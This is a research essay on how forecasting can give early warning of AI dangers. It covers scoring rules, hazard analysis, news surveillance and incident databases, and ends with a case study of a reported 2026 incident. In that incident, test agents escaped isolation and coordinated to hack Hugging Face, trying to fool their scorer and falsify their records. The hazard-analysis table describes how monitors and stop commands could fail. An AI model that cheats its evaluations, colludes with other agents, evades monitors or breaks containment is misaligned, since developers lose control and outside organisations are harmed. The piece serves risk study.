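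The forecaster gives its best answer and the probability $q$ that the answer is right. Another language model then checks whether the answer means the same as the true one. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Higher scores are better here, unlike with the usual Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the forecaster gives it probability $q$, the expected score is $2pq - q^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe, and an honest forecaster can expect to score $p^2$.

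An answer's average score is the square of its chance of being right, so an answer with a 50% chance averages 0.25, while one with a 5% chance averages 0.0025. Training only on this score gives a model little reward for searching for good answers to hard questions. The researchers found that the model did explore less, so they added a reward for simply getting the answer right.

That fixes only part of the problem, because the forecaster still submits a single answer. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance that the next major AI accident will involve cars and a 10% chance that it will involve water supplies. It will answer "cars" every time, and nobody will see the 10% estimate for water supplies. A warning system would work better if it collected several answers with a probability for each, which would also show how much probability the model leaves for everything else.

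The answers in the training set are also fairly conventional, mostly names and places, and usually one to three words long. Models wrote about 745,000 draft questions from 248,000 news articles, and filters kept 52,183. The filters removed every question with a numerical answer, so the set has no questions about how many people an accident will kill or how much it will cost.

The larger limit is that someone still has to choose the subject. Someone who asks which company the government will invest in doesn't have to name the company, but must already have thought of the government buying shares. A question about which AI system will cause the next major accident could likewise cover a system that nobody suspected, but it would miss a danger that didn't take the form of an accident.

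## Finding developments that nobody has listed

An organisation that wants to ask about less obvious dangers can search for those dangers deliberately, or it can watch for odd events and write questions when it notices one.

One reason to look for unlisted developments is an estimate that Samotsvety made in 2024. Its forecasters considered more than a dozen possible catastrophes, from war to alien invasion, and estimated the chance that each would kill over a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They gave AI 10%, natural pandemics 22% and war 23%. They also gave "the unexpected" 21%, although, according to one of them, they had "really tried to catalog everything that could plausibly go wrong".

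Only four people answered that question, with estimates from 15% to 30%. The category also seems to include a few dangers from an appendix, such as famine, which the forecasters had thought of but didn't have the energy to forecast. So only part of the 21% is for unknown unknowns, but the full figure is still about twice the one for AI.

### Scenarios and imagined failures

In a scenario exercise, people act out a possible future. One player might run an AI company, another a regulator and a third a group of hospitals, while a facilitator announces what happens in each simulated month. Suppose the company has to withdraw the model that schedules the hospitals' operations. The hospital player asks how long the hospitals can manage without it, and nobody knows. This unknown is worth recording because it could become a forecasting question about how many hospitals will depend on a single AI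 supplier by a given date.

rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, are sceptical of detailed scenarios. (These are the usernames of Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, who lead Sentinel, a small group that watches for signs of global catastrophes.) They argue that this kind of reasoning has a poor record once it stacks many conditions on top of each other. If a scenario has eight steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all eight happen is

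$$0.8^8 \approx 17\%$$

They also think something missing from the scenario will very likely matter, such as public anger about water use slowing AI down.

This is a strong objection to treating a scenario as a forecast, but it matters less if the scenario is only a source of questions. Forecasters can ask a separate question about each of the eight steps, and several may be worth asking even if the scenario as a whole turns out to be wrong. The missing factor is a harder problem because it won't be among the eight steps.

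Another method is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for planning projects. Team members imagine that their plan has failed, and each writes down why. For a set of forecasting questions, the instruction might be: "It is the end of 2027. An AI system has caused a disaster, and none of our questions covered it. What happened?" Without the condition that no question covered the disaster, most people would probably describe a danger already on the list.

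People should write their answers alone before discussing them. This stops the first speaker from setting the subject for everyone else and produces the separate lists that capture-recapture needs.

### A hazard analysis of an AI agent

Both methods rely on people's imagination. Hazard analysis gives people a checklist of ways each part of a system could go wrong, including the parts that nobody is worried about. Chemical engineers developed one version, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in the 1960s. Engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and apply guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse", "late" and "as well as" to whatever should be flowing. "Reverse", for example, makes them consider what would happen if liquid flowed backwards into a storage tank.

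STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, applies a similar idea to commands. It suits software because an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. One part may give the wrong command, or give the right one too late.

Suppose a company tests how well an AI agent can hack by giving it a practice network to break into. A gateway blocks the agent from most of the internet but lets it download software. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the agent's activity log and can stop the test. An engineer starts the test and receives the monitor's alerts.

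The analysts first identify the loss they want to avoid, which here is harm to an organisation outside the test. Then they describe the hazards, which are dangerous conditions that could lead to that loss. One hazard is that the agent can reach outside computers, and another is that it keeps running when nobody controls it.

Next they draw a diagram of who controls what. The engineer starts and stops the test, the monitor can also stop it, and the gateway controls the agent's connections. The diagram also shows the information that comes back, such as the log that the monitor reads.

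**Unsafe commands.** The analysts consider four ways each command could cause a hazard. The table shows this analysis for two of the commands.

| Problem | "Stop the test" | "Block this connection" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The monitor mistakes a real company's server for part of the practice network | The gateway trusts a download site that passes requests on to other sites |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The monitor stops the agent while it is repairing damage | The gateway blocks the monitor's alerts to the engineer |
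| It comes too early or too late | The monitor reads the log once an hour, but the agent needs only ten minutes | The gateway blocks an address after the agent has already stolen a password there |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The command stops the agent but not the helper programs it has started | The block lapses when the gateway restarts |

The analysts then work out what could cause each entry. The monitor might mistake a real server for a practice one because the company checked the agent's intentions and surroundings only once, at the start. After the attack on Hugging Face, Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, accused OpenAI of relying on a single early assessment like this. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Alabi argued that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and that each change should lead to a new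 assessment of what the model can do and whether the task should continue. In the diagram's terms, the monitor gets no signal when the agent acquires a new tool.

A simpler reason the helper programs could survive is that the stop command might reach only the machine the company assigned to the agent, while the agent has started them on a different one.

**Questions.** Two of these failures can now become forecasting questions:

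1. By 31 December 2027, will an AI developer, an affected organisation or a government agency report that an AI agent, or a program it started, kept running for at least an hour after a person or a monitoring system ordered it to stop?
2. By the same date, will one of them report that an agent under test had unauthorised access to another organisation's computer for at least 24 hours before the developer stopped it?

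Both questions should count only cases that begin after the question opens. Their time limits are somewhat arbitrary, and both depend on someone disclosing the failure. But each points to something a developer could fix, such as a stop command that doesn't reach every program.

The questions cover cases that a more dramatic question would miss. The State of AI Report has an open prediction for 2027 that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after someone shuts down the original. An agent under test arguably isn't deployed, and a helper program isn't a copy of the agent, so both questions could resolve Yes without the prediction coming true. The prediction's wording may be too loose to settle such arguments. The report's graders marked five of its ten predictions from 2025 as "partial", two as hits and three as misses.

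This example is also much easier to write after July 2026 than before. It is now widely known that an agent under test can attack a real organisation, so an analyst who fills in the table today hasn't predicted it.

Another problem is the number of possibilities. Two commands produced eight entries, so a real system with 30 commands would produce 120. If two things can go wrong at once, there would also be 7,140 pairs of entries to consider. Language models could draft them all, but somebody would then have to decide which deserved a question.

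The diagram also limits what analysts find, as a list would. This one contains a single agent, so none of the eight entries involves two agents working together. HAZOP's "as well as" might have prompted someone to ask what else the agent could communicate with besides the practice network. But the analysts would still miss a danger from a part of the world they hadn't drawn, such as a rival company copying the test without the gateway.

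### Do these methods find more hazards?

The evidence for these methods is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain past or future events that were described as either certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations for the events described as certain, with a larger share of concrete incidents. Whether the event was past or future made little difference. This supports telling people that the disaster has definitely happened, but longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, and nobody could check these against a real cause.

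In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA, a hazard analysis method, on a car's automatic emergency brake and on a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to use without people, but it could outperform human experts if the researchers designed the collaboration carefully. Newer models are probably better. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company. He concluded that the method could find causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and that its fixed steps would let language models do more of the work. This is encouraging, but he demonstrated STPA without testing it against other methods.

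Counting hazards would be a poor test of the structured method. People with eight boxes to fill will usually find eight things to write, so the method could produce a longer list without adding anything useful. The method also takes longer, and people without one might do as well given the same time.

A better test would use past accidents whose causes investigators have established. Researchers could assign a different method to each of several groups, give them all a description of each system as it was before the accident and equal time to study it, and count how often each method identified the actual cause. As in an audit of coverage, the people and language models taking part would have to have no prior knowledge of the accidents.

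### Sentinel's search for signals

The second route needs less foresight. Sempere came to it partly through disappointment with forecasting AI. In *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, he writes that forecasting "suffers when you don't know what the right question to ask is". He thinks people may be unable to picture a threat years ahead but still able to spot it weeks or months before it arrives.

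Sentinel's first system searched the news for keywords, passed the results to a language model, and emailed the forecasters about anything urgent enough. Keywords are a poor way to find something new, since nobody knows which words to search for.

NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron* describes the later system, which reads whole sources instead. These include Google News, GDELT (which also supplied most of FutureSearch's seeds), a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page. A language model filters the items, and software groups similar ones. A person reviews what remains and removes more. The forecasters then discuss the results and publish probabilities in a weekly roundup.

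The most recent figures seem to be in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, which reports that Sentinel processes millions of news items, 20,000 to 40,000 Reddit forums and hundreds of Twitter accounts every week. A small team reads the results. In late 2025, it had five part-time forecasters, who cost Sentinel about $85,000 a year.

A cheap first pass makes broad searches affordable. rai and NunoSempere estimated that a shallow reading of one Reddit forum would cost about 50 cents, so reading 100,000 forums once would cost about $50,000. At the time, Sentinel was spending about $500 a month on such services. It had found that it could use a cheaper model for the first reading and needed the expensive models only for what the cheaper one had selected.

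The roundup for 20 April 2026 shows how a signal becomes a question. Anthropic had said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and banks in Germany and the Bank of England were examining the risks. In response, the forecasters gave a combined estimate of 14%, with individual estimates from 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or series of attacks would do more than $15 billion of damage within a year (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). They also gave a 1.6% chance that a cyberattack would be followed by a fall of at least 27% in the S&P 500 within ten trading days.

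News about AI prompted these questions, but neither requires AI to be involved, so an attack would count even if the hackers hid their use of a model. The forecasters could also use history, since they estimated that three email worms from the early 2000s had passed the $15 billion mark.

A stranger example from the same week began when Virginia joined an agreement between states to give the presidency to the winner of the national popular vote. The forecasters estimated the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% if the agreement took effect and survived in court, and 1.6% otherwise. One forecaster thought the agreement would raise the chance from 2.5% to 7%. Civil war was already on Samotsvety's list of dangers, but someone working from that list probably wouldn't have thought to ask about the agreement.

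### Sentinel's record

Sempere gives two examples of lead time. Before Sentinel existed, he and a colleague, Misha Yagudin, anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made about $19,000 on prediction markets. He was disappointed that they hadn't helped enough people leave. Sentinel had warning of Iranian strikes on Israel both a week and a day in advance, and its emergency team met but took no action.

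These are good forecasts, but they don't show that watching for signals reveals dangers nobody has listed. American officials had been warning publicly about an invasion of Ukraine for weeks, and many people were already asking whether it would happen. The forecasters succeeded by believing the warnings in time, which is detection rather than coverage.

Sentinel also reports a Brier score of 0.1777. For comparison, someone who said 77% on every question would get about that score if 77% of the events happened:

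$$0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 0.177$$

That score is excellent for questions that are nearly coin-flips and poor for easy ones. As rai and NunoSempere acknowledge, it is unclear what to compare the score with, because they don't select questions for difficulty. The score also leaves out any event for which Sentinel never wrote a question. Readers would learn more about Sentinel's method from a list of these missed events, but Sentinel doesn't seem to have published one.

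An outsider could make one by auditing Sentinel's archive of roundups, much as MITRE audited the warnings from EMBERS. The audit would also give a lead time for every event that Sentinel noticed.

### What a filter throws away

The Eye of Sauron looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors. A filter needs some instruction like this, because a model can't usefully search millions of articles for "anything interesting". But deciding that something is a precursor requires an idea of what it might lead to.

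A network administrator might complain in a forum post that AI agents from two different companies keep restarting each other. This could be the first sign of a serious problem or just an annoying bug. If the model can't connect it to a million deaths, it will probably discard the post, and no forecaster will see it.

Repetition helps if the filter's mistakes are random. Suppose it has a 30% chance of keeping any one post about the problem, and five people write about it. The chance that at least one post gets through is

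$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

However, if the model rejects the first post because the subject doesn't resemble any catastrophe it has learned about, it will reject the other four for the same reason, and even a hundred posts might work no better than one.

Having people check a random sample of the rejected items wouldn't help much either. If 20 of two million rejected items concern the new danger and people read 200, they have about a 0.2% chance of finding even one of the 20. A second filter with a different instruction would be better. It could, for example, keep anything that experts on the subject would find hard to explain. This would let in a lot of nonsense, but it wouldn't require a theory of how the event might kill anyone.

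Sentinel seems to apply its million-death rule flexibly. It has followed reports on Reddit of "AI psychosis", in which people appear to lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, even though such cases are unlikely to lead to a million deaths.

The instruction can also go out of date. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* advises against relying too much on a named list of threats, partly because attackers respond to defences. If a government spends heavily on stopping AI-designed bioweapons, a terrorist may choose another kind of attack. This applies less to accidents, such as a fault in a hospital's scheduling system, because nobody plans them to get around defences.

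### AI incident databases

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI and of events that could lead to harm. A question writer can take an entry and ask whether the same failure could happen on a larger scale or in a more important setting.

The entries can also reveal problems with existing questions. In August 2026, an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given the work to other groups. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the team had been responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks. Several forecasting questions depend on OpenAI's own risk ratings, so forecasters could usefully ask whether OpenAI will publish a full set of ratings with its next flagship model. If it doesn't, some of the older questions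 might be impossible to resolve.

Software labels the OECD's entries and writes the explanations, sometimes with odd results. OECD's *Roblox Deploys AI System Sentinel to Detect and Prevent Child Predatory Behavior* (2025) concerns a tool, unrelated to the forecasters of the same name, that scans chat messages on a gaming platform for signs of child exploitation. The monitor classed it as an AI incident because its use had "directly led to harm prevention", so a count of incidents would have included a system that was protecting children.

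The other problem is delay. One entry in the AI Incident Database's *Reddit* listing, about a Massachusetts man who reportedly used chatbots to harass people, is dated 23 January 2025. He agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking that month, so the harassment must have happened earlier. A question writer who relied on the entry would have learned of this use of chatbots only after investigators had caught someone and built a case.

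Late reports can also give a question the wrong answer. Suppose there are 40 AI accidents in one quarter and 60 in the next. If the database has every accident from the first quarter but only half of those from the second, it will show a fall from 40 to 30. A question about whether accidents will increase would then resolve No if resolved straight away. Waiting another six months would mostly fix this.

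The databases nearly provide the monthly count that an AI version of ForecastBench's surge template would need, but entries could rise because there were more accidents, because more journalists were writing about AI, or because the labelling software changed. A question writer could reduce this problem by counting only entries that involve a death or a documented financial loss.

### Eight true alerts and a hundred false ones

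Searching widely produces a lot of questions, and most of them will concern things that never happen. Suppose an organisation has 5,000 questions, of which ten concern real events that are on their way. Its forecasters raise an alert for 80% of the real events and for 2% of the rest:

$$10 \times 0.8 = 8 \qquad\qquad 4{,}990 \times 0.02 \approx 100$$

So only eight of about 108 alerts, or 7.4%, are true. The share is this low, even though the forecasters are right on 98% of the questions, because quiet questions outnumber real events by 499 to one.

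If the forecasters caught all ten events, the share of true alerts would rise only to about 9%. To make half the alerts true while still catching eight events, they would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.16%.

Frequent updates make things worse. The 2% might be the chance of a false alarm in one round of forecasting. If the organisation repeats the exercise every week and the errors are independent, the chance that a quiet question sets off at least one false alarm in a year is

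$$1 - 0.98^{52} \approx 65\%$$

That would be more than 3,200 questions. The actual number would be lower, because the same questions would tend to set off false alarms repeatedly, but it would probably still be far above 100.

The usual remedy is to check each alert before acting on it. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (Zhang, 2022) proposed an organisation built around this idea, with 50 to 1,000 staff compared with Sentinel's handful. "Cold teams" would review every question every three to 12 months. "Signal teams" would watch the news and other data for anything that should change a forecast, such as reports of unusual pneumonia in one city. "Hot teams" would then update the forecasts, ideally within 24 hours. If the probability of a disaster passed a preset threshold, the centre would alert people who could respond, with luck several weeks before the worst of the crisis.

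Suppose a hot team keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. About seven true alerts and five false ones would remain, which a busy official might read, but the team would have dismissed roughly one real event. The calculation assumes that the second check is independent of the first. If both teams rely on the same mistaken news report, the second will approve many of the first team's errors.

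Zhang wanted the forecasts to be private by default. This would let the centre ask about dangerous information that a public site like Metaculus tries to avoid. But outsiders would find it harder to check the centre's record, and anyone without access would get no warning.

The proposal was less definite about AI than about pandemics. Zhang admitted that nobody yet knew what the clearest warning signs for AI would be, and hoped that researchers would work them out over the following decade while the centre trained its forecasters. So the centre would have been good at watching for signs that someone else had identified, but it would still have needed hazard analysis, or something like it, to find those signs in the first place.

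Widening the search can increase the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the organisation adds another 5,000 questions about more obscure dangers, and only two of them concern real events. At the same error rates, it will gain 1.6 true alerts and about 100 false ones. That is about 62 false alerts for every true one, compared with about 12 for the original questions.

That may still be worthwhile, depending on what people do with an alert. If looking into each one costs $500, checking the 100 or so new alerts would cost about $51,000, or roughly $32,000 for each real event found. That is cheap if the events are disasters and somebody can do something about them. A reader of Zhang's proposal doubted that anybody could, and asked for examples of useful actions that would be possible only with the extra time a forecast gives. Evacuating a city 62 times for nothing would be unacceptable,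 but calling the company concerned would be a reasonable response to an alert that is probably false.

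## Which questions were open before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of what the forecasting platforms had covered, because it surprised many people and outside investigators have described it in detail.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (Two of the three work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their account but didn't pay for it.)

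OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them, so they tried to learn how to fool it. On 11 July about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scorer. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

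Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion using its own AI before OpenAI contacted it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Houdini, meet AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that on 21 July, ten days after the break-in, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

### What counts as a match

Forecasters could have asked about at least five parts of this event:

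- whether AI was capable of such an attack
- whether agents would choose to carry one out
- whether hundreds of them would coordinate
- whether the developer would fail to contain them
- how long it would take to trace the attack to its source

In this section, a question covers part of the attack if it opened by 7 June 2026, a month before the week the investigators studied, and if the attack would settle it. A question is a near miss if the attack should have changed its forecast but wouldn't settle it.

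Most of the available forecasts date from months before the attack, and forecasters may have changed their views by July.

### The closest matches

Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) fits the failure of containment best. It opened on 9 May 2025, 14 months before the attack, and covers access to systems outside an AI's "designated environment". The agents got onto the internet from a test that should have confined them, and then entered another company's servers. The attack clearly matches the question's title, though it could still fail a condition in the detailed criteria.

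The forecast was much too late. In November 2025, the 16 forecasters' median date was 20 November 2028, 28 months after the attack. They gave only a 25% chance that the event would happen before 8 April 2027. The median on Metaculus had been 10 July 2028 in July 2025, so it had moved four months later, even though OpenAI's models had become much better at hacking over roughly the same period. With so few forecasters, the two who joined in between could account for the change.

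Forecasters were paying more attention to other topics. By 20 June 2026, 143 forecasters had made predictions on a Metaculus question about the highest AI benchmark scores before September. In mid-June, the entries rated most likely in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* included maths scores, a new Claude model and adverts in ChatGPT.

Another Metaculus question fits the agents' choice to attack. It was about whether someone would report before 2033 that an AI had "independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system". OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so the access was independent in the relevant sense. The question's background describes the concern as actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted. A copy of the question on Manifold, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*,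 stood at 88% in April 2025, and the original stood at 95% that June.

A forecast of 95% sounds like a strong warning, but the deadline was seven and a half years away. If the risk were the same every year, it would come to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7.5} \approx 33\%$$

a year. Forecasters probably expected more of the risk to fall in later years, which would make the figure for 2026 lower still. A short deadline would have been more useful to anyone deciding what to do that year. Metaculus had tried one in *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which had the end of 2024 as its deadline. It was open for a single day that December, forecasters gave it 5%, and it resolved No. Repeating it every year would have shown whether the danger was becoming urgent.

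Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) was about the first report of someone using an AI agent to do significant real-world harm. The median prediction from its 43 forecasters was May 2024. The question closed to new forecasts in June 2023 and was still unresolved two years later, so forecasters couldn't have used it to warn anyone in 2026.

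Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is a more debatable match. It had been open since at least April 2023 and stood at 89% in July 2025. It resolves Yes if a leading AI that nobody trained to cause harm causes or attempts significant harm, and the public finds out. Under the rules, "attempts" is broad enough to include a chatbot that started telling people not to install security updates.

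However, the rules exclude a student who trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes and finds that it breaks out of a real one, because the question is meant to cover harmful goals that arise spontaneously. OpenAI's test looks a little like the student's, since OpenAI had set its agents to hacking. But the agents' reasoning makes it hard to explain the attack as only the result of too much ability. Researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the attack was "definitely rogue" in the sense that an instruction to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended. A Yes seems likely, though the person who wrote the question has to decide.

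Two searches failed to find the page for another Manifold question, "By 2029, will an AI escape containment?" If a YES resolution requires the AI itself to run on somebody else's server, breaking into one wouldn't be enough.

### Near misses

The conditional trees interviews produced a question about AI systems that seek power, which the Forecasting Research Institute posted to Metaculus and Manifold. The Manifold version, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, stood at 66% in May 2025, with eight traders. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes autonomous hacking, which the agents plainly did. But the question also requires that the system cost at least $5 million to develop and that its developer try to disable or destroy it. Stopping a test leaves the model intact, so it probably wouldn't count.

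This is odd for a warning sign. The question would stay open if an AI hacked a company and the AI's developer carried on as before, even though that would be more worrying than a prompt shutdown.

A judge could reasonably resolve Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* as yes or no based on the attack. The question is about a "deployed" system, and OpenAI was still testing these agents. It excludes tests on simulated targets, but Hugging Face was a real target. Manifold showed 60% in February 2026, with only five traders.

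Questions about damage also failed to cover the attack. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance of an incident that year costing over $100 million. One reader commented that it was hard to imagine such an expensive incident without an AI autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. The July attack showed something close to that autonomy but caused no known damage on that scale. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records no theft of customer data. The attack also wouldn't settle Metaculus' catch-all question, which requires 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Both questions leave the method open, but a serious failure of control can easily fall below their thresholds.

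Manifold's question *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* stood at 82% in April 2025. It resolves yes only if an AI spreads to 50 devices, at least ten of them belonging to someone else. The investigators describe agents moving through Hugging Face's systems, but not copying themselves onto them.

The most frustrating omission is a question that McCaslin and colleagues drafted but apparently never posted, on whether there would be a "deceptive behavior warning shot" by 2030. It could resolve Yes if an AI from a top developer did something unintended and the resulting inquiry reported that the AI may have deceived its developers. Concealment counts as deception. In July the agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found successful, small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Whether this qualifies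 is arguable, because the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person, but the scorer was the developer's own test.

The question isn't among the four indicators from the study that the institute lists as open for public forecasts. Somebody had imagined the danger and paid for the difficult work of operationalization, and then the public platforms never got the question. (It was also rather loose. A developer could trigger another of its clauses with a sentence about deception in a routine safety report.)

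### Coordination and slow attribution

Wijk and colleagues describe coordination on a scale that none of these questions covers. One agent acted as an organiser and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results might help the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

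A search for earlier questions about agents colluding found none. That is weak evidence that none existed, since a question might have used another word, such as "swarm", and one search can miss an obscure page. But such a question wouldn't have been hard to write, for example: "Will a developer report that at least ten agents it meant to isolate worked together on something it had forbidden?"

The gap matters because coordination may be the part of the attack most likely to recur. In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses the discovery of another message board used by OpenAI's agents. He lists agents inventing their own ways to communicate among the things that most worried him about both incidents, and he expects this to become more common as models improve.

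The delay in tracing the attack is harder to assess. AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* asks why the escape took so long to detect and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed it first. It also notes that the incident would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. After the attack, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that considers an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, inferred that OpenAI had not had such monitoring before.

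A question about how quickly a developer would discover an escape might have drawn attention to that weakness. Finding out whether anyone asked one would take a separate search of the platforms' archives.

### Which kind of miss

| Part of the event | Best question found | Forecast | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Independent access before 2033 (Metaculus) | 95%, June 2025 | Covered, but with no date to act on |
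| Choice to attack | The same question | 95%, June 2025 | Covered, but with no date to act on |
| Failed containment | Access outside an AI's environment (Metaculus) | November 2028, as of November 2025 | Wrong forecast, and few forecasters |
| Coordination | None found | None | Probably unasked |
| Slow attribution | Unknown | None | Unsorted |

Capability appears beside the choice to attack because an attack requires both. Some other questions were about capability alone. One was the neglected question on OpenAI's cyber risk levels. Another, Manifold's *Stephen Casper*, was about whether hacking ability comparable to that of Anthropic's Mythos model would be widely available by the end of 2026. It stood at 90% on 17 June. The attack wouldn't settle either question, but the second showed that traders expected very capable hackers soon.

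"Probably unasked" is a guess, because a better search might find a question about coordination. The label is also right only if somebody had described this sort of coordination beforehand. Otherwise, it was an unknown unknown. Somebody had probably described the general idea, since collusion between AI systems is an old worry in AI safety. It is much less likely that anybody had described agents sacrificing their own test results to help others cheat.

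The mismatched questions matter less because Metaculus had also opened a question about access outside an AI's environment. Without that question, failed containment would probably have counted as a case of unsuitable criteria.

### Was it foreseeable?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry out the attack was unsurprising, although the exact details would have been hard to predict. Good evidence supports this view. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task that would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which tests AI systems' hacking skills, had reported that the same model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

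The agents' behaviour had a precedent. The institute had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking exercise, and the model tried to get into the system that ran the test, which set off a security alert. The incident shares two of the main features of July's attack, an impossible exercise and an agent that targets the test itself. FutureSearch describes another well-known escape, in which Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a restricted environment and emailed a researcher, but it is less relevant because Anthropic's researchers had told the model to try to escape.

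Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more surprised. She has written that she began the investigation with a fundamentally wrong idea of what had happened. She expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She thought the reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She also thought the agents had wanted to steal the answers. She was surprised that they made sacrifices for each other and tried to falsify records.

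She held these expectations after the attack was public. If a specialist who knew that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face still didn't expect 1,200 agents on a message board, someone writing questions in June would have been very unlikely to specify that scenario.

Cotra and Epoch AI don't really disagree. Epoch AI was writing about whether the models could carry out the attack, while most of Cotra's surprises concerned how the agents organised themselves and what they wanted. Forecasting platforms had several questions about models' abilities but apparently none about agents organising themselves, partly because ability is easier to measure. Benchmarks score it, but nobody regularly counted cases of agents helping each other to cheat.

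Pueyo goes further than Epoch AI. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, he argues that the attack fits what writers on AI risk had long predicted, and that this makes their other predictions more likely. He has a point about the general pattern, in which an AI goes to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. But a broad prediction can fit many events, so one success is less impressive than it would be for a specific prediction.

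*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, about when the attack happened. In the scenario, they emerge after a company openly releases a capable model, and they copy themselves until there are about 100,000 by November. Most of them are trying to make money. A government preparing for that scenario would have watched openly released models, but the attack came from inside a developer's own test.

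### What one attack can show

The platforms' questions covered three of the event's five parts, but that 60% depends on how the event is divided and doesn't measure their coverage of AI events in general. Splitting coordination into the message board, the organiser and the sacrifices would give three out of seven, or 43%. Choosing a famous surprise also makes gaps more likely, because people remember the events they didn't expect.

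One case can still show that a particular failure is possible. In this one, a relevant question was open for 14 months, and its forecasters expected the event more than two years later than it happened. More forecasters or a series of short deadlines might have helped, but a second question with the same wording wouldn't have.

The Hugging Face attack also may not have been the first event to meet that question's terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and entered real organisations' systems without permission. If any of those incidents took place before July, such an event had already happened without anyone noticing. The rate is about one in 47,000, so a developer that starts 50,000 agents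 should expect about one such incident. Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's were different, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a forecaster who had known the figure in 2025 would have had good reason to forecast an earlier date.

### The questions that came afterwards

After the attack, the platforms had much more specific questions. One on Metaculus is whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that the "swarm" took a copy of any OpenAI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 9 September the forecast was 7%, based on 14 forecasters. There is little evidence, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

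Another question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, stood at 10% on 31 July. It had 96 forecasters, six times as many as were forecasting the escape in November.

The question about weights is useful, but it concerns an attack that has already happened. Cotra is more worried about what comes next. She thinks that within about six months of the investigation, AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A question about such an operation would be open before the event, but if the agents hid well enough, the answer would be wrongly recorded as No.
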